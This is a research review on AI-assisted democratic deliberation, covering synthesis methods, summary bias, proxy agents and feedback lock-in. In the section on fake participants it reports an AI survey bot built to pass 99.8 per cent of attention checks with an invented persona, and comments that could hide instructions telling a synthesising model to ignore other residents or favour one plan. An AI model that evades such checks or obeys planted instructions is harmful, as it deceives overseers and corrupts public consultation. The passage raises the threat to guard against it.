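People who haven't yet used such a system seem more likely to distrust it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025, using quotas to match the population in age, gender, region and education. The survey described twelve jobs involved in running a deliberation, including recruiting members, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read six of the descriptions, picked at random, three with an AI doing the job and three with humans doing it. After each one, they rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process, such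 as whether they trusted it and thought it fair.

| | Effect of AI instead of humans | 95% confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.30 | −0.34 to −0.26 | about −0.15 |
| Expected quality | −0.29 | −0.32 to −0.26 | about −0.22 |

The average penalty was small but clear. It was larger among people who thought AI risky, and smaller among people who saw benefits in AI or thought it could develop human traits such as humour or morals. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. In the researchers' model, someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three attitudes to AI would be slightly more willing to join an AI-run session than a human-run one, by about 0.12 points. Someone one standard deviation more sceptical than average on all three would be less willing, by about 0.72 points.

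An AI-run deliberation could therefore lose many of the people most likely to question the machine. Those who remained would tend to be more trusting, so their approval would be weak evidence of how the absent sceptics would judge the result. The German finding is also compatible with Cohen and Kugelberg's worry, because distrust may keep some people away while those who take part trust the machine too much.

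People were especially reluctant to let AI summarise contributions, organise arguments or combine opinions, which is awkward for the loop because its synthesis step requires these tasks. They objected much less to AI checking facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think it is less suited to that job. The researchers had not planned this comparison between tasks, so it needs repeating.

The survey measured what people said about imaginary sessions. Sharoff contrasts it with DeepMind's experiments, where people judged actual AI statements and often liked them. Experience might reduce the penalty, but people have to decide whether to join before they have any. The survey compared AI with human organisers, and residents might be more willing to join an AI session if their real alternative were no consultation. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025, in either direction.

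### What a perfect synthesiser would still lack

Better design could remove several of these objections. Residents could choose the questions, the text could record disagreements, and public distrust might fade with good experience. But if the collective will is indeterminate, even a perfect synthesiser could only apply a chosen rule, and people could reasonably have chosen a different one.

Claiming perfection would also be dangerous in itself. Revel and Pénigaud argue that if people could claim that one account embodied exactly what the people want, they could use it to silence opponents in the name of a will those opponents supposedly share. Officials could tell residents campaigning to reopen the airport that the system had already given their views the proper weight. Democracy needs a gap between the people and whoever speaks for them, so that the losing side can keep arguing that the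 decision was wrong.

Better predictions would not make the machine a participant either. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that by Habermas's standards chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users type without reconsidering their own commitments. This is a serious objection to having a machine justify a decision, but a much weaker one to having it take notes for the people who will.

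The members of an assembly also get to know one another and can defend their proposals as a group. Revel and Pénigaud concede that nothing similar happens when people contribute separately to a synthesis, but add that close bonds can lead to conformity.

The critics' position allows for a machine that prepares a discussion between people. Sætra wants AI to support human deliberation without replacing it, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes one untested way to do this. The system would link each clause of its draft to the contributions behind it. To check a link, it would remove a contribution and rewrite the clause. If the warning about the airport's soil disappeared without the mechanics' letter, the letter was probably its source. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three per round. People would have to approve the final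 text and could veto it.

This would answer much of the communicative objection for residents who met to argue over the draft. If the whole city met in groups of five, everyone could take part, but each person would hear from only four others and would still depend on the machine to learn what the rest of the city thought.

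## Can one synthesis speak for everyone?

A machine that tells residents what the rest of the city thinks has to combine many people's opinions into a text. Sometimes those opinions don't form a consistent whole, even when each resident's own views are consistent.

### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose three residents discuss whether the city should build homes on the airport apron. They agree that it should build there if the ground is safe and homes matter more than open space, and that otherwise it shouldn't.

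| | Is the ground safe? | Do homes matter more than open space? | Should the city build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for building, but a majority opposes building. Legal scholars first described this problem in courts where several judges vote, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

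In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no better voting rule can remove it. They considered any set of claims that includes two independent claims and a third that is true exactly when both of the others are. They then asked for a procedure that meets four conditions:

- it works for every combination of consistent individual views;
- it treats everyone's views equally;
- it settles each claim only by what people think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim;
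- it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

No procedure meets all four. A city could avoid contradictions by accepting an answer only if more than two thirds of people support it. If more than two thirds accept each reason, then more than one third accept both, so fewer than two thirds can oppose building. But in the table, no answer has more than two thirds support, so the city would not accept an answer to any of the three questions.

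The writer of a synthesis can sometimes remove the contradiction by changing the proposal. For example, if the homes go on the old car parks, where nobody doubts the soil, Ana and Carla both support them. The writer can also report all three majorities and point out that they contradict each other. When people vote on whole statements, as they do with the Habermas Machine, the winning statement will be consistent if every draft is.

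But a fluent text can also hide the clash. One version could report that most residents think the ground is safe and that most want homes more than open space, and recommend building. Another could report that most residents oppose building, give Ben's and Carla's reasons, and recommend against it. Both would describe the residents accurately, and someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

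### Several statements instead of one

If one text can't represent everyone, a machine could write several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to write a short list of statements that represents a population's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. The statements may contradict one another. Earlier methods choose from statements participants submitted, whereas this one can also use new statements from a language model.

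The method sends the model two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks the model to predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, given what that person has written. A generative query asks it to write a new statement that a certain number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. For 100 people and four statements, the method works like this.

1. A generative query looks for the statement whose 25th-highest rating is as high as possible.
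2. Discriminative queries predict everyone's rating of it. The 25 people with the highest predicted ratings are matched to the statement and leave the pool.
3. The method repeats these steps with the remaining 75 people, then with 50, then with 25.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the list has a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to n/k people, rounded up or down. The property rules out any group for which all of the following are true:

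- the group has at least n/k members;
- some statement, on the list or not, would get a certain rating or higher from all of them;
- all of them give the statement they were matched to a lower rating than that.

Suppose that, of 100 residents, 60 want homes on the airport land, 25 want to leave it open and 15 want the planes back. With four statements, n/k is 25. Two statements about homes, perhaps one for renting and one for owning, represent 50 of the 60 who want homes. The 25 who want open land are numerous enough to get a statement of their own. The last statement has to suit even the least satisfied of the remaining 25, ten who want homes and 15 who want planes, so it might only call on the city to keep the land and create jobs there. The 15 could all dislike it without breaking the guarantee, because they are too few. They would be guaranteed a statement only if the list had at least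 seven, since 100/7 is about 14.3.

Even the group of 25 is not guaranteed a statement of its own. Suppose one member is equally happy with a statement about homes that leaves the runways open, and the method matches her to that statement. The other 24 are then too few to claim a statement of their own.

Proportionality is also the wrong protection for knowledge that few people have. In a city of a million, the two mechanics who remember the fuel leak would be entitled to a statement only if the list had 500,000 statements. Their warning matters because it may be true, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how many people give it.

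### Can the method handle a city?

A generative query has to include what everyone has said, and a million long interviews won't fit into one request to a language model. Fish and colleagues prove that smaller queries can fail badly in the worst case. With 1,000 people, a method that shows the model at most 125 people's views at a time could need more than 500 million generative queries to guarantee a fair list of four statements.

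That result relies on a contrived population, in which many small groups each have a statement that only they like. If opinions vary in simpler ways, random samples are enough. The sample size then depends on how complicated the opinions are and how many statements the list has, but not on the size of the population. Doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample size in the proof by at least 16. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also notes that generative queries take many calls to a language model.

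### Trials of the list

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, a subject on which a single agreed statement would probably have little substance. A hundred Americans answered open questions about their views and rated five example statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered the method's queries. It was bad at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software for that.

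A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each of the list's five statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. That average was 5.31, and 84 people gave their assigned statement one of the top two ratings.

A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and just asked for five statements, the average rating was 5.15, and 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. Much of the success therefore seems to come from offering five different statements and matching each person to one they like.

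The predicted ratings were fairly accurate. They were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the model had a lot of information about each person: their written answers, which typically took 26 minutes, and their ratings of four other statements.

Fish and colleagues recommend a check before anyone uses such a list for an important decision. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's list, and the list would be accepted only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds to object. This would return the list to the people whose opinions went into it, whereas in the trial a different group rated it.

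Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, let statements differ in length and limit the total number of words. A statement then needs this many supporters:

supporters needed = words in the statement × people / total words allowed

They tested this on comments by 41 people from the Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words, or four words per person. A 40-word statement therefore needed ten supporters. *UberX 自用車載客*, the archive of Taiwan's Uber votes, offers a similar rule for choosing comments. Everyone has the same amount of virtual money, and a comment can be chosen only if its supporters can afford it together.

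Limiting the words given to each view stops a list from giving fringe opinions too much space. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one sentence per view would make the two look evenly matched. Under the new rule, the view held by nine people gets nine tenths of the words.

The sequel also shows how the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, only groups twice as large are guaranteed representation. In the case with 100 people and four statements, the threshold rises from 25 to 50. If predicted ratings can be off by one point, the guarantee also stops covering groups whose statements fall short by two points or less. These are worst cases, and the method did much better in simulations.

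On the Bowling Green comments, the list averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a list that GPT-4o wrote in one go after reading all the comments. GPT-4o also supplied the scores, using a different prompt from the one that helped to build the list, and no residents rated either list.

### Which questions suit one statement?

A list helps a council that wants to know the range of opinion, or residents who want to see what their opponents think. It is less useful when the city has to do one thing, because the council can't carry out four plans for the same apron. Somebody still has to choose between them or combine them.

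A list may also miss the best combinations. At the airport, a list might have separated the wishes for jobs and for housing, and nobody would have thought of the college that met both. So a single blend suits questions where people want different but compatible things, especially if they can then reject a blend that leaves out too much of what they value. A list describes the public better on abortion, where many people's positions exclude one another.

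Some researchers are trying to build more protection for minorities into a single statement. The Habermas Machine gave minorities roughly their share of influence on the text, but no rule guaranteed it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a guarantee based on the proportional veto core. Roughly, a quarter of the people could block a statement if all of them preferred more than three quarters of the possible statements to it. The paper also raises the question of whether the machine's 16 drafts per displayed statement and four statements per vote are enough to find common ground among so many possible statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies fairness rules as the model writes, to the choice of each word or part of a word.

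A single statement may also have to give up some broad appeal to be useful. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of writing one on their website Habermolt, where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. Two language models assessed how representative each statement was by judging, on behalf of each user's agent, whether it was better than a simple one-prompt summary. They also scored its actionability, or how easily someone could turn it into policy, from 1 to 5.

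| Method | Representativeness (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) | Actionability (OpenAI judge / Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One prompt that asks for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that no method scores best on both measures. A statement loses most of its appeal by being specific according to the OpenAI model's scores, but very little according to the Anthropic model's. The size of the trade-off is very uncertain because the study used only ten discussions and had no ratings from users.

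### What AI summaries leave out

Every method so far relies on a model to read people's opinions without losing or distorting them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether models can do this. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise them. They asked another 4,500 people to state an opinion and judge a summary against it. They then trained a small model on those judgments to score the summaries from 0 to 1.

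The best summariser, GPT-5-Mini, scored 0.622 overall, and the worst scored 0.550. Scores rose as the models read more opinions, then levelled off at about 100. A city that sends a model a thousand opinions at once may therefore get no better a summary than if it had sent a hundred.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries scored lower on representing people who said yes than on representing everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

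The researchers then used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. One person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, because many people who felt out of step had said something quite common, and many with unusual views didn't know their views were unusual. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

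So group size doesn't explain the gap, but a fault in the scoring model could still explain part of it. The model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own judgments. If it has trouble recognising unusual opinions, it will mark a summary down even when the summary includes them. We also can't tell from an average whether a summary mentions most minority views faintly or omits some of them altogether, a difference that is crucial for the mechanics.

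Evidence is mixed on whether the order of opinions affects a summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that summaries are sensitive to order, citing research by Zhu and colleagues. But the study of 18 models found no meaningful effect of order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) finds that a speech's position in a debate affects whether it gets into the summary, and that summarising in stages reduces the problem. However, a rare concern can drop out at each stage. A city could easily check for order effects by shuffling the contributions, running the summary several times and comparing the results.

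A model may also fill a summary with what it already expects people to think. Boehmer and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list opinions about an obesity drug without showing it any of the 80 patient reviews. That list scored 3.15 out of 6, higher than the 2.75 for a list GPT-4o wrote in one go after reading the reviews. Their full method scored 3.39, which was not clearly better than the list written without the reviews.

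A list can therefore look representative even if none of it came from the people it is meant to represent. On familiar subjects, a guess based on a model's general knowledge may match public opinion well, but it can't include what only these people know. Before trusting a synthesis, a city could ask the same model to write one without the interviews. If the two are almost identical, the interviews probably contributed little.

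### Letting an AI agent speak for you

An AI representative takes part in a discussion when its user has no time to. On Habermolt, it first interviews the user and keeps a written record of their views. It then checks regularly for new discussions and joins those on which it judges it has enough information. It writes an opinion for its user, ranks the statements that agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The website picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

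By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 meaning the same in content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users on the subject averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, though nearly all the agents had a substantial memory of their users.

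The comparison is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from interviews on the subject, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Agents that users ran with their own software, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Agents with longer memories had slightly less distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a subject is replacing the agent's information about its user.

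Users could correct an agent's opinion at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had posted an opinion through the site revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction usually updated the agent's memory for future discussions but did not change opinions the agent had already posted elsewhere. The more active an agent had been, the more of these opinions its user would have to find and fix.

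Low and colleagues cite a formal standard for such agents from Jarrett and colleagues (2025). An agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if that person had taken part. This test is demanding in a group of five, but in a city of a million one person almost never changes the outcome, so an agent could misrepresent its user completely and still pass. The test would have to replace many people with their agents at once, because if thousands of agents are biased in the same direction, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

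### Predicting the public

A bolder idea is to simulate citizens who never take part. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore asks whether AI could predict what a whole population would conclude if everyone deliberated. She suggests that the benefits might, up to a point, outweigh worries about legitimacy. But she rejects using AI merely to add up people's raw opinions. She thinks laws get their authority from citizens exchanging reasons, so a detailed picture of public opinion can only be a starting point.

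The simulation she trusts most is a large enough random assembly of people, which she argues shows roughly what the public would think if it had the same chance to deliberate. In Ireland's 2018 referendum, about two thirds of voters supported legalising abortion, close to the share in the citizens' assembly that had considered the question earlier. In France, polls found majority support for 13 of 14 major proposals from a citizens' convention on climate.

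The political scientist Dominique Schnapper objects that the same people might reach different conclusions if someone else spoke first. Landemore admits that nobody has settled this by running several assemblies from the same population in parallel. The nearest case is from France in 2019, when 12 of 18 regional assemblies separately called for new democratic ways to manage the move to a greener economy. The same gap would affect any test of an AI simulation, because researchers need to know how much human assemblies differ from one another before they can decide whether a simulated one is close enough.

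So far, groups of language models don't behave much like groups of people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs in which five AI agents, using leading models from late 2025, discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. Before discussion, the agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as people's. Discussion brought people in the human assemblies closer together, but it left the agents slightly further apart, though still far more alike than the people.

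Flechtner also used an index of whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For each pair of members, it compares how similar their reasons are with how similar their preferred policies are:

index = 1 − 2 × average of |similarity of reasons − similarity of preferences|

If two people's similarity is 0.8 on reasons and 0.7 on policies, their index is 0.8. If their similarity on reasons stays at 0.8 but their similarity on policies is only 0.1, the index falls to −0.4. People can therefore score well while disagreeing, as long as their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about reasons. Human assemblies improved by 0.099, while AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate improved by 0.029. These AI groups did worse on some ethical disputes than on practical questions such as where to put a bridge.

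Giving the agents different personalities based on real survey answers made them more varied than people, but the index didn't improve. In this small test, the agents tended to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, whereas people mainly changed their preferences. A simulated debate can therefore start with realistic variety and still develop unrealistically.

Flechtner goes too far in arguing that these results also undermine generative social choice, which relies on models to predict what people will approve. Answering a survey for itself is a different task for a model from predicting a person's ratings after reading several pages of that person's views. Fish and colleagues' predictions were fairly accurate on abortion, a very divisive subject. The results are a much stronger objection to agents that know little about the people they represent.

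The result also depends on how a system combines the views of its simulated citizens. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI agents stand in for lawmakers and rate draft statements from 1 to 5, and the draft with the highest average wins. A draft that eight of ten agents rate 5 and two rate 1 averages 4.2, so it beats a draft that all ten rate 4. The two agents that gave the low ratings could represent the only lawmakers the winning draft would harm.

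### Participants who don't exist

Even a system that takes views only from humans has to verify who they are. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet rules were fake. One college student had sent more than seven million of them under invented names. Much of that fraud was crude and repetitive, but a language model can write a million comments that all sound different.

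Surveys have the same problem. Researchers often include attention checks, questions meant to catch careless or automated answers. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI respondent he had built passed 99.8 per cent of these checks. It kept its invented age, job and opinions consistent from one answer to the next.

A proportional list makes it hard for a few fake participants to win a statement, but a larger number can win one and also deprive a real group of its claim. With 100 real people and four statements, it takes 34 fakes to claim a statement, because there are now 134 participants and a quarter of them is 33.5. The 25 real residents who want open land then fall below the threshold and lose their claim. With a list of seven, which would protect the 15 who want planes, 17 fakes are enough. Longer lists therefore protect smaller minorities but also make it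 easier for fakes to claim a statement.

An attacker may not need many comments, since a single one could hide an instruction for the model to ignore everyone else or to favour one plan. Fish and colleagues warn that their method needs protection against this before any important use. A designer could have the model process each comment separately and pass on only a short, fixed set of facts about it, though that would remove some of the detail that makes open answers valuable.

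The city can keep out most fake residents by mailing each real resident a single-use code. This would exclude people without a fixed address unless officials found another way to reach them. Some residents would worry that the city could trace their opinions, so it would have to store the codes separately from the answers. The city could also interview a random sample of residents in person and compare their views with the online results, which might show whether many people had let a chatbot answer for them.

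## Does repeating the loop narrow what people believe and imagine?

Even if every participant is a real resident who answers in person, by the second round they have all read the same synthesis, so some of their answers repeat what it said. A system that counts those answers as new evidence will count its own earlier output as public opinion.

### How a group could lock in a mistake

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this worry mathematically. In lock-in, one set of beliefs or values dominates and persists despite contrary evidence. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity, such as how much fuel is in the ground under the airport apron. Each round has three steps.

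1. Each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and averages it with her earlier ones. This average is her private belief, and she becomes more confident in it as her measurements accumulate.
2. She combines her private belief with the AI's latest estimate to form an overall belief, giving more weight to whichever is more confident.
3. The AI pools everybody's overall beliefs and broadcasts the result.

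People in the model never talk to one another. In the second step, each person mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own view, although the AI built it partly from what she had reported. She therefore counts her own view twice. The AI then pools and broadcasts these inflated beliefs, and everyone counts them again.

Whether these echoes grow or fade depends on three numbers. N is the number of participants, including the AI. λ1 is how far the AI trusts each person, and λ2 is how far each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full, and 0 means ignoring it. The threshold is:

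(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

Each unit of confidence a person reports adds λ1 units to the AI's estimate, which then adds λ1λ2 units to the belief of each of the N − 1 people. The left side of the equation is therefore the factor by which confidence multiplies on each trip from the people to the AI and back. Overall beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if this factor is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is more than 1.

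With N = 101, there are 100 people and one AI.

| Trust on both sides | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | Strength of an old belief's echo after five trips | Where beliefs settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | about a thousandth of the original | on the truth |
| 0.2 | 4 | about a thousand times the original | on a falsehood |

With trust of 0.2, confidence in the earliest reports quadruples on every trip, while new measurements keep arriving at the same rate and soon stop making any difference. In the researchers' simulations, the outcome changed at the same threshold. Beliefs converged on the truth when the left side was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

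The paper's main text writes the theorem with the symbol for the private belief, which makes it unclear which belief goes wrong. The theorem makes sense only for the overall belief, which includes the AI's estimate, and the proof in the appendix measures the error in that belief. A private belief is an average of one person's own measurements, so it always converges on the truth. So even in a locked-in group, everyone's own evidence still points to the right answer, and they would find it if they ignored the AI.

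The falsehood might also be small, because the theorem rules out reaching the exact truth but doesn't limit how close the group can get. With trust of 0.2, the final belief depends mainly on the first few rounds, when the independent errors of a hundred people largely cancel. The model's equations give a typical final error of less than a tenth of the error in one person's measurement. The greater harm is that the group stops learning. A measurement made five trips later has about a thousandth of the weight of one from the start, so a late soil test would barely change anybody's mind.

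In a city of a million, trust of just over 0.001 on each side would cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and may care less about a poll of five million strangers than about a talk with five friends. The model also fits an ordinary chatbot better than it fits the loop. People may think of a chatbot as an outside expert, whereas residents would know that the city's synthesis came from their own interviews, and some would take that into account.

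### A simulated crowd and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in words, using 100 agents that all ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents' starting opinions were based on posts from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority" and updated their opinions. The instructions described the authority as an expert, but it ran on the same model and took its opinions from the group. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had clustered near one end of the scale.

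The instructions may have caused some of this. The agents had to take an unambiguous stance and avoid calling an issue complex, which would push any group towards the extremes. The model's own leanings may also have influenced which side won. In one published exchange, an agent began with the view that the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had lost her legacy because she was too proud to retire earlier. The authority offered the more flattering view that staying had shown resilience, and the agent adopted it. Both views were already present in the group, so repetition alone can't explain the choice. The agents' opinions converged, but they received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether they would have resisted correction.

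For evidence from real life, the researchers turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. After removing conversations that looked automated, they had a language model list the concepts in each one, and arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. They concentrated on concepts to do with morality, politics or religion. To score the variety in users' messages, they repeatedly picked two concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both:

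diversity = 1 − log(average of (size of tree / size of shared branch)) / log(size of tree)

If the tree holds a million concepts and pairs typically share a branch of a thousand, the average ratio is 1,000 and the diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. The diversity of all concepts taken together fell in both groups. The researchers also looked at the three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model, since a newer version might have learned from more recent users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, six measures of diversity all pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of these results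 were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Several things other than a feedback loop could explain the drops. A new version may be better at some jobs, so people use it more for them. Users may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. The analysis relies on only three dates, and anything else that changed around the same time could distort the results. Qiu and colleagues admit they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

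The measure also records the topics people discuss rather than their opinions. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would look almost identical, and a user would look the same before and after the chatbot changed their mind. The conversations are therefore weak evidence that people's beliefs are converging, and no evidence yet of lock-in.

### How an AI can enlarge a small bias

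Controlled experiments give better evidence about one trip around the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad on average, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified 65 per cent of sets as "more sad".

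New participants then judged more faces, saw the program's answer each time, and could change their own. The researchers measured whether participants' first answers, given before they saw the program's, became more biased over the session. Other groups saw answers from people instead, or a false label. Each group had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | What participants thought the source was | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
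|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | a person | no reliable increase | no reliable increase |

Both the program's stronger bias and the "AI" label had an effect. People who knew they were dealing with a program changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent for people who were disagreeing with another person.

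The program exaggerated the bias because people's judgments were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it output "more sad" every time. If the training answers reveal nothing about the faces, a program trained to match as many of them as possible does best by always giving the more common answer.

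A synthesis could make the same mistake. If 53 per cent of residents guess that the soil is clean and 47 per cent guess that it isn't, a system designed to find the most widely acceptable statement may report that the soil is clean. The next round would then start from what looks like a settled fact. The risk is greatest when people are mostly guessing, which is also when the city most needs evidence from elsewhere.

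Accurate AI had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an always-accurate program reduced the error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, and a longer session reduced it by 3.6 points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points pushed people's estimates upwards. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two had equally large effects.

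A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew financial managers as White men 85 per cent of the time. People who looked at these pictures became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager, whereas people who looked at abstract patterns did not.

In these experiments, the researchers followed the bias from people to an AI and on to new people, but they never retrained the AI on the judgments of people it had already influenced. It is therefore unclear whether the bias would keep growing or level off if the loop repeated. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from reading a plan for the airport, where people have time to check the reasons.

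### When everybody gets the same good idea

It is good for beliefs about a fact to converge if they converge on the truth, but a city choosing between plans benefits from having many to choose from. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that researchers disagree about AI and creativity partly because they confuse the novelty of a single work with the diversity of everything a population produces. For example, ten residents using an AI might each write a more original proposal than they could have written alone, but all propose the same idea, such as a lake.

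In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and found this pattern. Some people worked alone, some received suggested metaphors from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the AI only to help explain it. The researchers converted each metaphor to numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar it was to the average of the others in its group. Lower similarity means more variety.

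| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions reduced diversity, measured as 1 minus similarity, by about 6 per cent among native speakers and about 9 per cent among non-native speakers. When people supplied the metaphors themselves, there was no reliable loss of diversity. But the explanations did become more alike, so the AI was still standardising how people expressed their ideas.

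Dong and Yakura also gave three language models the background of each real participant and had them write metaphors in that person's place. The most varied of these simulated groups had 75 per cent of the diversity of the people who worked alone, and was also less varied than the people who had received AI suggestions. Raising the models' randomness increased diversity, but only one setting came close to the human range, and about one in seven of the words it produced was gibberish. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and writing metaphors is very different from proposing public policy. But a city that simulated its residents instead of interviewing them would probably start with fewer ideas.

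This loss of variety will be hard to prevent by asking people to avoid AI. Independent raters who didn't know how the metaphors were written rated the ones written with AI suggestions as more creative. Each writer therefore gains from using the suggestions, even though everyone shares the loss.

### How variety changes as more people use AI

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how the loss of diversity grows as more people use the same AI. They collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks under each of four conditions: people wrote alone, people finished an AI's draft, the AI finished a person's draft, or the AI wrote alone. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In the published examples, people suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, that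 a vast cloud was passing, or that an artist was erasing an illusion. All three of the AI's examples involved dark matter.

If a share x of the population uses the AI, the average difference between two randomly chosen answers is:

diversity = (1 − x)² × P + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

P is the average difference between two answers written without AI, A is the average difference between two written with AI, and B is the average difference between one written with AI and one written without. The formula follows from the chance of drawing each kind of pair.

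Under the formula, a little AI use can increase variety. Suppose P is 0.6, A is 0.3 and B is 0.7, so that AI-assisted answers resemble one another but differ from everyone else's. Diversity is then 0.6 when nobody uses the AI, 0.62 when a fifth of the population does, 0.575 when half does and 0.3 when everyone does. In the study, however, diversity generally fell as use rose, and it fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. Contributing to the answer preserved more variety than copying it, but less than working without AI. Average quality generally improved as use increased.

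The loop would be at the far end of this curve, because the system sends its synthesis to everyone. A city that wanted to benefit from a few unfamiliar ideas might do better to show each one to only some residents.

Results also depend on whether people and AI take turns. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI agents, or both created stories over several rounds. The experiment used 879 people and 996 requests to GPT-4o, according to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). The AI-only networks started with the most varied stories, but their diversity score then fell by 0.034. The mixed networks' score rose by 0.098, and they finished with the most varied stories. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, attributes this to people adding new material while AI preserves continuity.

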